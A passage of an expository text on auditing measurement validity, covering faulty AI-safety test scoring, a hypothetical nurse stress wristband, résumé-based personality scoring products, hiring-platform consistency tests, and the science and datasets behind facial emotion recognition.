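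Software faults in an audit can be hard to spot. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of five AI safety tests, run on two small language models. They had edited the test questions in ways that should or should not change the answer, then measured how the scores moved. For one kind of edit on two of the tests, the scoring program never read the edited part, so every "edited" question was identical to the original and the models looked perfectly stable. In another case, a program that extracted answers could read only 44% of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong. While repairing the first fault, the researchers introduced a new one that also made differences vanish, and they noticed it only by inspecting individual outputs.

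Li, Fan and Zhuang propose six checks, including whether edits reach the scoring program and whether repairs have caused new faults. None of their ten combinations of test and model could have passed all six, because two of the checks were not yet in place. This single self-audit shows that such faults can occur without leaving any sign in the published numbers, but not how common they are.

The wristband could have a similar fault. If the software resets itself each morning to the wearer's resting level, a coffee before the reset may have no visible effect, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that caffeine does not matter. The auditor can better guard against this mistake by including a change that must move the score. Fixing thresholds in advance would not prevent the mistake. Su and Zhang added artificial signals of known strength to their data to see whether their method would find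 them. It found strong signals of one kind but missed another kind at every strength they tried, so their negative result could not rule out signals of the second kind at those strengths.

### What the usual documents record

Developers could report this evidence in several existing standard documents. *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, lists questions for dataset creators, including whether they observed each value directly, got it from the people concerned or inferred it from other data. If they did not observe it directly, they should say whether and how they validated it.

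Suppose the vendor of a wristband trained its stress-scoring software on volunteers who either rested or did arithmetic against the clock, and labelled all the data from the arithmetic as "stressed". A datasheet would show that the vendor inferred the label from the task. But its questions do not require a definition of stress or say what counts as adequate validation, so the vendor could answer the one about validation by saying that two engineers had checked the labels.

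In a model card, a format Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, developers state a trained model's intended and unsuitable uses, report its performance for different groups and describe the test data. The vendor could report that the software recognises "stressed" volunteers 90% of the time in every age group without addressing whether arithmetic under time pressure resembles a nurse's stress. A careful writer can still use the card to limit a claim. One of Mitchell and colleagues' example cards, for a smile detector, lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use because annotators labelled how faces looked, not what people felt.

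Saif Mohammad's 2022 ethics sheet for emotion recognition covers a whole task rather than a dataset or model. It lists fifty considerations, starting with how developers frame the task and whether they should build the system at all. Someone planning the wristband could use it to ask whose idea of stress the score reflects and who might be harmed by a wrong score. The sheet has no place to record test results for a particular product.

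By contrast, the Validity Card, which Li and colleagues designed for scores computed from text as part of their Construct Validity Protocol, consists almost entirely of test results. Its five parts cover stability, convergent evidence, discriminant evidence, differences between groups that should score high and low, and prediction of later outcomes. Stability and discriminant evidence are the minimum. Li and colleagues also suggest testing an outcome that the construct should not predict. For example, if the stress score predicted nurses' height, body size would probably be affecting the score. The card has no part for what happens when people act on the score, which is the fourth link in Kane's chain. A hospital would therefore need something like both documents, using the ethics sheet to shape the claim and the card to report the tests.

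Developers often leave the most relevant parts of such documents empty. In *What's Documented in AI?* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. A filled-in section may also contain very little information. Li and colleagues themselves completed only two of the five parts for their gratitude score, because the others required independent measures or outcomes that their dataset lacked.

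### A one-page construct record

A shorter, one-page document could give the definition, the tests and the permitted uses of a score. The record below is for the hospital's wristband and uses invented results from a trial with 100 nurses.

| Entry | Stress score |
|---|---|
| Original claim | A nurse whose score stays above 70 for ten minutes is stressed and would benefit from a break |
| Definition of stress | Feeling unable to cope with the current demands of work. Excludes physical effort and excitement |
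| Who chose the definition | Nurses, two occupational psychologists and the hospital, before testing. The vendor could comment |
| Indicators | Heart rate and skin conductance |
| Training label | Whether a volunteer was resting or doing timed arithmetic |
| Rival causes | Walking, stairs, heat, caffeine, fever, medication |
| Auditor and access | External. Scores and raw signals, but no code |
| Scoring | Required: signals match clinical sensors in 90% of minutes. Found: 96% when sitting, 81% when walking. Failed for walking |
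| Generalisation | Required: intraclass correlation of 0.90 between two bands. Found: 0.92. Passed |
| Construct | Required: in 50% of alerts, the nurse reports stress of at least 5 out of 7. Found: 23%. Failed |
| Rival cause tested | Required: one flight of stairs adds fewer than 10 points. Found: 31. Failed |
| Differences between groups | Not known. Too few nurses to compare skin tones or users of heart medication |
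| Decision | Not tested, because the score failed earlier tests |
| Claim after the audit | The band records heart rate and sweating accurately when the wearer is sitting |
| Permitted use | Nurses may look at their own signals. Managers receive no scores or alerts |
| What would reverse the verdict | A new version that meets the same thresholds with different nurses |
| Next review | After any change to the software, or in 12 months |

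The vendor might propose renaming the score "arousal" and keeping the alerts. The new name would be more accurate, but managers would still offer breaks to nurses who had just climbed the stairs. If the score also missed a fifth of stressed periods, as in the earlier calculation, some struggling nurses would not be offered a break.

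## Do personality scores used in hiring pass such audits?

The results in the wristband's record were invented, but researchers have audited real products in a similar way. One detailed audit examined software that estimates job applicants' personalities from their résumés. An employer who uses such software relies on the claims that its scores are stable, that they measure personality, and that they predict job performance. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a count of the words in a résumé would be very stable and might predict performance in a job that involves a lot of writing, but it would not measure personality.

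Rhea and colleagues tested the first claim on two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, between November 2020 and September 2021. Both estimate personality from the text of a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Employers can then rank applicants by how closely they match an ideal candidate. Humantic AI listed Apple, PayPal and McKinsey among its customers, and Crystal claimed 90% of the Fortune 500, but neither company said how many customers used the product for hiring rather than other purposes, such as sales.

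Humantic AI and Crystal both score four traits from DiSC, a commercial personality test (dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness). Humantic AI also scores the Big Five traits, which psychologists use widely (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which it reverses and calls emotional stability). Humantic AI advertised an accuracy of 80 to 100%, and Crystal advertised 80%. Neither company explained its calculation in enough detail for a customer to know what "accurate" meant.

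### How the audit worked

Rhea and colleagues recruited 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied a résumé, 92 a LinkedIn profile and 32 a Twitter account. The researchers bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 and submitted pairs of inputs from the same student that differed, as far as possible, in only one facet. A week into the tests, Humantic AI noticed the audit and offered to collaborate. To stay independent, the researchers declined, giving up possible access to the model and its data.

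A product had to meet two requirements to pass a test. First, its scores from the two versions of the input had to have a rank correlation of at least 0.90 on every trait, the bare minimum that Nunnally and Bernstein set for decisions about individuals. Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same people. Second, neither version could give reliably higher scores overall.

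The table shows the lowest and highest rank correlations across the traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same file, scored again at once) | 1.000 | Above 0.999 |
| A month passed before the same file was scored again | 1.000 | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| File format | 0.822 to 0.918 (PDF and plain text) | 0.982 to 0.998 (PDF and Word) |
| A LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
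| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.090 to 0.394 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

Both products gave similar scores when the researchers submitted the same file twice, although Humantic AI narrowly failed the one-month test because its openness scores shifted slightly. Humantic AI passed the file-format test.

Crystal failed that test on dominance (0.82) and influence (0.83). With 89 students, the true figure for dominance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.88, so sampling error probably does not explain the failure. Two students scored about 30 on steadiness with a plain-text résumé and about 60 with a PDF, while two others had scores about twice as high with plain text. Crystal's scores also fell into clusters, with no student between 40 and 50 on steadiness, so a small change in how the software read a file could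 change a student's score substantially.

### Why a LinkedIn profile changed the result

The disagreement between résumés and LinkedIn profiles is more serious, because both products let employers compare an applicant scored from a résumé with one scored from a LinkedIn profile. Crystal scored both sources on the same day, so a software update or a change in the student is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Its dominance scores from the two sources correlated at only 0.23. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, 0.23 is the product of each score's correlation with true dominance. At least one of the scores must then correlate with true dominance at 0.48 or less, since 0.48 × 0.48 is about 0.23.

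For Humantic AI, the two sets of scores in the table are four months apart, which might explain why they disagree. A smaller comparison avoids this delay, because the researchers scored the original résumés and the LinkedIn profiles over the same period. For the 27 students whose original résumés did not mention LinkedIn, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from −0.31 to 0.30. These estimates are imprecise because the sample is small, but they give no sign that the delay caused the disagreement.

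Adding a LinkedIn address to a résumé changed Humantic AI's scores almost as much as replacing the résumé with a LinkedIn profile. Extraversion scores with and without the address had a correlation of 0.077, and the students' median extraversion rose from 4.1 to 6.4. These runs were also about four months apart, but Rhea and colleagues found a more direct cause. When a résumé contained both a LinkedIn address and an email address, the software permanently linked the two. It then produced the same personality profile for any later document with that email address, even if the page was otherwise blank.

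The researchers also changed a LinkedIn profile's personality score by submitting a linked résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". In one case, the software linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had named as a reference. An applicant's score could therefore depend on a document the employer had never seen, or on another person's contact details.

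### What the audit could not settle

The participants were students in similar subjects at one university. They may differ less in personality than applicants in general, which would lower the correlations. Rhea and colleagues chose them partly because employers also compare similar people, so the correlations may still be realistic for a graduate job in technology, but they may not apply to nurses or sales staff.

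Some differences may have arisen because students rewrote their LinkedIn profiles over seven to ten months, or because the companies changed their software. Neither company published a schedule of updates, so the results describe only the versions on sale in 2020 and 2021.

The audit did not compare the scores with a personality questionnaire or with job performance. It also left out the match scores that employers use to rank applicants, because the researchers did not know how employers define an ideal candidate. The instability of the scores is enough to support Rhea and colleagues' conclusion that neither product could count as a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions.

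Another objection is that people behave differently in different settings, so a difference between the scores from a résumé and a LinkedIn profile need not be an error. Aizenberg, Dennis and van den Hoven (2023), in *Examining the assumptions of AI hiring assessments*, make a broader version of this argument. They accept that a number can represent how much weight someone can lift, but they deny that creativity or teamwork has one true value across workplaces. They argue that employers should learn how a person varies between settings, and that the applicant should be able to discuss what this variation means.

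This is a good reason to doubt single scores for such attributes, but it is not a defence of the two products. Their makers offered one set of scores per person and treated the sources as interchangeable, which assumes that the setting does not matter. Submitting a text file instead of a PDF also does not change the social setting. Aizenberg and colleagues would prefer a conversation in which employer and applicant work out what the applicant's experience means, but this would be hard to offer to hundreds of applicants.

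### Identical CVs and job-fit scores

More recent products often use general-purpose language models, which can give different answers to the same input. *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. In these tests, the platforms scored job fit, meaning how well an applicant matches a job description. The results are relevant to whether hiring software gives stable results, but they are not direct evidence about personality scores.

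According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members used their real work histories to apply for jobs as a legal officer and a technologist. For each job, the group posted ten identical advertisements and submitted the same CV to all ten. On Talenteria, the legal officer's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10, and the technologist's from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal's scores varied less, with the technologist receiving 28% in eight of the ten applications.

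If an employer had rejected everyone below 6 on Talenteria, two of the ten identical legal officers would have failed. When Privacy International set up this rule in a second round, the platform applied it inconsistently, rejecting two technologists who scored 2.83 but not others with the same score.

The group also asked ChatGPT to write a CV for each person from a list of previous jobs and the text of the advertisement. These CVs scored higher on both platforms, although one still contained a placeholder where the degree should have been. Talenteria replied that a CV tailored to the wording of an advertisement may appear to match it more closely because it contains more of the same terms. This explanation is plausible, and it describes construct-irrelevant variance, since the applicant's experience had not changed. But the test does not show that the platforms score AI writing higher because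 it is AI writing, since the staff's own CVs were bare lists of education and work, and the group did not test a CV that a person had tailored to the advertisement.

Another of the group's complaints is weaker. Manatal raised the legal officer's score from 60% to 70% when the group added a requirement for Chinese, English, Arabic, Russian, French or Spanish, even though the CV listed no languages. A CV written in English is reasonable evidence that the applicant knows English, but that does not explain why the score rose by ten points.

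Talenteria also offers interviews with an AI interviewer. The staff gave the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The sessions were not quite identical, because the interviewer generated different follow-up questions and sometimes repeated a question or failed to ask the next one. The staff answered every follow-up question by saying they would have to get back to the interviewer. The variation may therefore come from the conversation as well as the scoring, but it would affect an applicant either way.

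Talenteria (2026) told the group that it had since replaced OpenAI's GPT-4-generation models with GPT-5 models, changed its scoring and allowed recruiters to override scores. It releases a new version about once a month. The findings may therefore no longer describe the product, but evidence that a current version works could go out of date just as quickly.

Talenteria also pointed out that human reviewers can disagree about the same CV. HRreview's *Research finds that recruiters are not consistent when reviewing resumes* offers some support for this. It reports a study by the company Kickresume in which six recruiters judged 12,000 pairs of job advertisements and résumés, some of them repeated without the recruiters' knowledge. The recruiters reached different conclusions about the same résumé on different occasions. Neither test shows whether people or software are more consistent, which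 would require giving both the same applications from many real applicants. Ten copies of one CV show how much a score varies, but not whether that variation is large compared with the differences between applicants.

One advantage of software is that a developer can easily score each CV ten times and use the average, though applicants would still benefit from copying words from the job advertisement.

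### Do automated scores measure personality?

Researchers usually test whether automated scores measure personality by comparing them with people's answers to a personality questionnaire or with ratings by observers. Both standards are imperfect, because applicants may describe themselves too favourably and an interviewer sees only how someone behaves in an interview.

Text that people write for other purposes has given weak results. Peters and Matz (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to infer the Big Five from people's Facebook posts. The inferred scores correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average (range 0.22 to 0.33). Models trained specially for the task had done about as well, but a correlation of 0.29 explains only about 8% of the variance. Error in the questionnaire is not the main reason the correlation is low. If the questionnaire's reliability were 0.80, correcting for it would raise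 the correlation only to 0.32. Newer language models may do better, but they are still limited by how much evidence of personality the posts contain.

Interviews give software more suitable material because everyone answers the same or similar questions. In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues trained models on people's words, tone and nonverbal behaviour in three sets of mock interviews, with 1,073 people in total. They tested the models on new people within each set and, as a harder test, across sets. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.’s 2022 Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* concludes that there was some evidence of validity for models trained on observers' ratings of personality.

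That evidence supports the claim that such a model, like the call-centre networks, predicts how people come across to observers. This is a narrower claim than that the software measures extraversion. For a sales job, seeming outgoing may be what the employer cares about, but the employer would still need to check that the result holds in real interviews, where applicants have more reason to put on an act.

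In *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?* (2023), a team led by the psychologist Jinyan Fan used a chatbot both to interview people and to infer their personalities from what they typed. Juji, whose platform ran the chatbot, says 1,440 people took part. Auburn University announced in *Auburn professor’s research shows artificial intelligence chatbot can effectively measure one’s personality* (2023) that the chatbot could infer personality as well as, or better than, traditional questionnaires.

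Master-HR's *Beyond personality tests* describes more mixed conclusions from the study. The scores had acceptable reliability and good convergent validity but relatively poor discriminant validity. An employer who used them to select for conscientiousness might partly be selecting people who scored well on every trait. However, Fan's team found that the chatbot separated the traits better than earlier machine-learning systems had.

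A smaller study, *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, evaluated a chatbot against a conventional test, using data from 159 job candidates and other professionals from Serbia and Montenegro. The chatbot showed good validity for extraversion and conscientiousness, but not for neuroticism, agreeableness or openness. Its scores were less affected than the conventional test's by people's tendency to present themselves well. That is an advantage in hiring, but it does not help much if the scores for three of the five traits measure something else.

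Hilliard's doctoral thesis, *Fairness and bias in algorithmic recruitment tools* (2024), reports more favourable evidence about tests in which applicants choose between images instead of rating statements about themselves. Using two commercially created tests, Hilliard found that machine-learning scoring could make a test more valid than manual scoring, with acceptable differences in personality scores between groups. She also found that well-trained scoring algorithms worked for neurodivergent people without producing biased outcomes. An image-based test avoids one of the problems with Humantic AI and Crystal, because every applicant responds to material that psychologists chose for the purpose. The thesis therefore supports purpose-built tests with machine scoring, but not inferring personality from whatever an applicant has written elsewhere.

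### Do the scores predict performance?

Even a perfect measure of personality might not help an employer choose between applicants. Humantic AI and Crystal both estimate traits from the DiSC test, but the DiSC website states that the test's own scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening".

Doubts about using personality tests in hiring are much older than AI. Rhea and colleagues cite a 1965 review that found little evidence that the tests predicted performance at work, and later reviews that reached the same conclusion. The Big Five made such tests more acceptable to psychologists in the 1990s, but critics still say the tests are often disappointing predictors of performance.

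Automated scores have not clearly done better. Fan's team concluded that the chatbot's scores had low criterion-related validity, meaning that they were only weakly related to the outcomes they should predict. In the study of 159 people, the chatbot's scores did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of about 0.22, so the scores may have had some predictive value that the study was too small to detect.

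The strongest figures come from software that scores how people handle simulated work, which tests skills more than personality. *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (2026) used written answers from an assessment centre, a set of exercises in which applicants deal with realistic business problems. Dolan (2026), in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?*, describes the method. The industrial psychologist Pieter Bronkhorst and his colleague Jurgen Becker collected 33 million words from 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs at 283 companies. An algorithm grouped words and ideas that tended to occur together into 38 themes, and psychologists gave them names such as "strategic thinking". Experts then labelled examples of each theme, and a model learned to recognise the themes in new answers.

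Bronkhorst and Becker tested the model on three new samples of leaders. Its scores correlated at 0.63 to 0.73 with human assessors' ratings, and at 0.51 to 0.54 with outside criteria, which Dolan describes as career outcomes. The 0.63 comes from 1,168 applicants whom three very experienced assessors also rated.

These results are much better than those for personality scores, but they have several weaknesses. The second sample came from a single manufacturing company and had only 80 leaders, so a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.66. Career progress is also only a proxy for performance, because it depends on opportunities and on what senior managers think of someone. People who write persuasively may get higher scores from the software and the assessors, and also impress their managers, even if they are no better at leading. Bronkhorst works for an assessment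 company, Evalex Talent Solutions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The themes were named after the algorithm had found them, which resembles what Li, Yu and colleagues call measurement by renaming. The expert labels reduce this problem, but they show only that the model finds what the experts called strategic thinking. Bronkhorst and Becker also count as an advantage that the model's scores were more spread out than those of the assessors, who tend to use a narrow part of the scale. Random error also spreads scores out, so a wider range is useful only if the extra spread reflects real differences between people.

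*Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning* (2023), an earlier study of short interpersonal exercises, supports the more modest claim that software can replace some of the assessors. Its machine scores accounted for most of the variance in the overall human ratings, and replacing one or more assessors with the software did not reduce how well the ratings predicted outcomes. The machine scores also seemed to match the assessors' ratings more closely when the assessors agreed with one another.

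When software copies assessors' ratings, any uncertainty about what those ratings mean also applies to its scores. Ingold, Heimann and colleagues note in *What do assessment center ratings reflect?* that researchers have argued for decades about what assessment centres measure. A "strategic thinking" rating may partly reflect how well someone did on one exercise. An employer could still use the ratings if they predicted performance, but should be careful about telling a rejected applicant that she lacks strategic thinking. To test properly whether the scores predict performance, a company could score new managers when it hires them, withhold the scores from their supervisors, and compare the scores with the managers' performance a year or two later.

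## Do emotion-recognition systems measure emotion?

The interview software in the previous section learned from observers' ratings of personality, so it predicted how applicants come across. Software that recognises emotions from faces often learns from observers' judgements too. Whether it measures emotion depends on what its makers mean by "emotion".

Suppose a student sits an exam at home while a program watches her through a webcam, a use that the European Union has largely banned in education. She lowers her eyebrows over a hard question, and the program reports "anger: 80%". The number could refer to any of four things:

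1. a facial movement, here the lowered eyebrows
2. the emotion an observer reads in her face, which might well be anger
3. the emotion she reports, which might be none, since she was concentrating
4. the emotion she has, which she may not notice or may not want to admit

### What the labels record

Psychologists usually describe facial movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It gives each visible movement a number. For example, lowering the brows is unit 4, raising the cheeks is 6, and pulling up the corners of the lips is 12. The codes describe movements only, whatever caused them. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) lists eight databases with such codes. *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that software that produces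 these codes agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit laboratory pictures taken from the front. In a 2017 competition among 38 programs on everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%.

The large image collections that developers use for training mostly record what observers see. AffectNet has about a million pictures from internet searches, and annotators sorted roughly 290,000 of them into eight categories, such as happy, angry and neutral. RAF-DB has nearly 30,000 pictures and seven categories. The annotators had only the picture to judge from. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, chose a leading model for each collection. One matched the RAF-DB annotators' labels 89% of the time, and the other matched the AffectNet annotators' labels 66% of the time.

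Fewer collections record what people say they felt. In DynEmo, one of the 25 databases, 358 people reported their emotions after watching videos or doing tasks such as using faulty software. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* used clips of Chinese and Dutch people who retold emotional events from their lives and rated how strongly they felt the emotion again. The speakers also picked the few seconds they thought showed the emotion best, so the clips are probably more expressive than ordinary conversation.

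No dataset directly labels the emotion a person has. Barrett and colleagues point out that every measure of emotion relies on human inference at some stage. This applies to bodily signals too, since skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when people are angry.

The labels in many older collections instead record which expression researchers asked people to pose. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue that researchers can use such pictures to study how people respond to a face but not how accurately they read emotions, because there was no emotion to read. Yet two-thirds of face-perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used pictures from four sources of mostly posed expressions.

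### Four accounts of what faces show

A developer who trains a program on labelled faces and sells it as an emotion detector is relying on a theory of how faces express emotion, even if the developer never states it. Microsoft stated its theory in the description of its Emotion API, a service that detected eight states including neutral. Barrett and colleagues quote the description, which said that these emotions were "universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

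This assumption comes from Ekman's basic emotion theory. Ekman proposed that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise exist in all cultures and that each has its own facial expression. The theory allows for exceptions, because people follow display rules, social norms about when to hide or exaggerate an emotion. But emotion detectors can only work if these exceptions are not too common.

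Appraisal theorists start from the judgements people make about events. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes the prediction that individual judgements directly produce individual elements of an expression. The student's brows might drop because she judges that something is in her way, which could happen in anger, confusion or hard thought.

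Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the 2019 review, is a constructionist. She holds that "anger" names a varied group of episodes that people make sense of with learned concepts, so no single facial expression corresponds to it. The psychologist Alan Fridlund proposed instead that facial expressions are social tools for influencing whoever is watching.

| Account | Prediction about scowling | What a program would need |
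|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion theory (Ekman) | Common in anger and rare otherwise, in every culture | A clear view of the face |
| Appraisal theory (Scherer) | Each part follows a separate judgement about the event | Video that shows the order of the movements |
| Constructionism (Barrett) | One of many faces people make in anger, and also common in other states | The situation, the culture and the person's habits |
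| Behavioural ecology (Fridlund) | Depends on who is watching and what the person wants from them | Information about the audience |

Researchers tested Fridlund's prediction on judo champions. They looked for the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips and which many psychologists consider a sign of real happiness. In the first sample, only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, all while interacting with someone. Across two samples, contact with an audience predicted these smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did. Winning a match is an unusual situation, but basic emotion theory would predict plenty of smiles in it.

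### How often do people scowl when angry?

Barrett and colleagues reviewed studies of the six basic emotions. They asked how often people make the predicted face when they have the emotion, and how rarely they make it when they don't. They call the first reliability, though psychometricians use that word differently, and the second specificity. Following earlier researchers, they treated rates of 70 to 90% as strong support for the idea that faces reveal emotions, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak.

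A meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants found that people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes on average. Averages for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The intensity of the face and the measured emotion had an average correlation of 0.31. For anger, Barrett puts the figure at about 25% in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, and adds that people also scowl when concentrating. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35%, counting partial scowls.

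Specificity matters just as much to anyone using an emotion detector, but the review could not give an overall figure for it because most studies do not report how often people make the face without feeling the emotion. As with the nurses' stress alerts, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. For example, a student might be angry 10% of the time and scowl in a quarter of those moments. If she also scowls in 1% of her other moments, 74% of her scowls occur when she is angry. If she scowls in 10% of her other moments, only 22% do, so a program that detected every scowl and reported it as anger would be wrong about most of them.

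People agree much more about what a scowl means when researchers give them a short list of emotions to choose from. With other options available, they may call the same face "determined" or "puzzled". In one study, the Hadza of Tanzania, who live mostly by hunting and gathering, described faces in their own words. They called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they often called frowning, gasping and nose-wrinkling faces angry too. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies. The claim that these expressions are universal therefore rests heavily on how people label pictures.

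### Is the link weak or strong?

In a later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found a similar pattern. The average co-occurrence of an emotion and its complete predicted facial expression was 0.13, or 0.23 if partial expressions count. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions.

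*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It argues that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols left studies of amusement out of their main analysis of happiness. The objection is reasonable, because *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013) found a close association between amusement and smiling in several experiments. The same review found a much weaker association between emotion and expression for surprise and disgust, and very little evidence on anger and fear.

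The two sides disagree mainly about the standard of comparison. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions influence faces, which may be what a theorist cares about most. But a program has to judge individuals. If the intensities of expressions and reported emotions both follow a normal distribution, then of two people picked at random, the one with the stronger expression will report the stronger emotion only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

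Other defenders of basic emotion theory have broadened it. In a 2019 paper, Dacher Keltner, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Alan Cowen argued that people have more than 20 expressions that combine channels such as the face and voice. If so, studies of six emotions in the face alone may understate how much emotion people show. Barrett and colleagues reply that the evidence for the additional expressions has the same weaknesses, and that too few studies have measured people's spontaneous facial movements during those emotions.

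More recent studies offer some support for each side. *More than just smiling* examined positive emotions in natural settings and found signs of distinct facial patterns for some of them. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* reviewed 15 studies of spontaneous expressions and found broad consistency across cultures, especially for happiness, sadness and fear, with differences in how often and how intensely people showed them. By contrast, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity.

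Researchers now agree to some extent on the point that matters most for software, which is that expressions are not a direct readout of an inner state. *How and Why Emotions are Expressed* (Nikolic, Kret and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of new research that includes a synthesis of 49 neuroscience papers. It reaches the same conclusion, and adds that what people feel and what they express can differ. Sauter is one of the paper's four authors, so a researcher can believe in many distinct expressions and still reject the assumption behind Microsoft's old service.

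### How many training images are posed?

A program trained on posed faces may perform worse on spontaneous ones. Khan and Stinson judged 46.5% of the 381 pictures they checked from AffectNet to be posed, and 35.3% of the 380 from RAF-DB. Both datasets take their pictures from the internet instead of a laboratory, which is supposed to avoid this problem.

These percentages describe the samples better than the full collections, because Khan and Stinson drew equal numbers from each emotion category, while both collections contain far more happy faces than any other kind. If happy faces are posed more or less often than fearful ones, the share in each full collection will differ from the share in its sample.

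Judging whether a picture is posed is also a measurement, and it needs the same scrutiny as the emotion labels. Khan and Stinson found no established method for still images, so they made their own rules. They counted a smile as posed if the lips moved but the cheeks did not rise. For other expressions, they looked for a recognisable actor in a film or television scene, a single-colour background, or a person looking straight at the camera in strong artificial light.

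Barrett and colleagues note that people can produce a Duchenne smile on purpose. The smile rule relies on that smile, so it will miss skilled posers. In *The portrait of Dorian Gray*, Straulino, Scarpazza and colleagues (2025) found that spontaneous smiles were smaller and slower than posed ones, but a single picture cannot show speed.

The other rules depend partly on how and where a photo was taken. A coder following them could class an angry face pulled for a friend in the park as spontaneous and a burst of laughter in a studio as posed. Whether a coder recognises an actor depends on which films they have seen. Khan and Stinson do not report whether two people applying the rules would agree, so the reliability of the judgements is unknown.

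Researchers could test the rules on pictures whose origin they already know, such as frames from recordings of people watching funny or frightening films. But these recordings often have plain backgrounds and controlled lighting, so the rules might classify many genuine reactions as posed. The audit shows that "in the wild" poorly describes collections containing film scenes and stock photographs, but its exact percentages are less certain.

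The share of posed images could also affect which emotions seem easy to recognise. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (Cong, Yurdum and colleagues, 2025) found that people recognised negative emotions better than positive ones in posed faces, and the reverse in spontaneous faces.

### Smiling faces with negative labels

Khan and Stinson also ran the two models on FairFace, a collection of about 108,000 faces that annotators had labelled by perceived race. They sampled 2,650 of the models' predictions and examined the faces that a model had classified as showing a negative emotion (anger, sadness, contempt or disgust). The last column below is what remains after subtracting the two shares they report.

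| Race as annotators saw it | Smiling | Neutral | Any other expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |

White faces that a model labelled with a negative emotion often had a visible expression other than a smile, perhaps a frown, but Black and Indian faces labelled this way seldom did. The differences from White faces were statistically reliable for every group in the neutral column, and for every group except Latinos in the smiling column.

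Khan and Stinson conclude that the models were more likely to assign negative emotions to people of colour even when they smiled. This may be true, but the percentages do not establish it, because they also depend on how often each group smiles in FairFace. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and 60% of all others, regardless of race. If half of one group's pictures show smiles, 8% of that group's negative labels will be on smiling faces. If 70% of another group's pictures show smiles, the share will be 16%, although the model treats both groups identically.

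A better test would measure the share of smiling faces in each group that each model labels negative. This would be close to a test of measurement invariance, because it holds the expression constant while the group varies. Khan and Stinson could have run it on the same pictures by coding a random sample of FairFace for smiles.

Differences between autistic and non-autistic people are another reason, besides race, to run such tests. *Mismatching Expressions* found that the two groups move their faces differently when they express anger, happiness and sadness. The researchers tracked points on the face instead of using emotion-detection software, partly because others had criticised the software's accuracy. *Sensing technologies and machine learning methods for emotion recognition in autism* (Banos, Comas-González and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 studies and observed that many of the models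 used with autistic people were trained on data from people without autism.

### Tests of newer models

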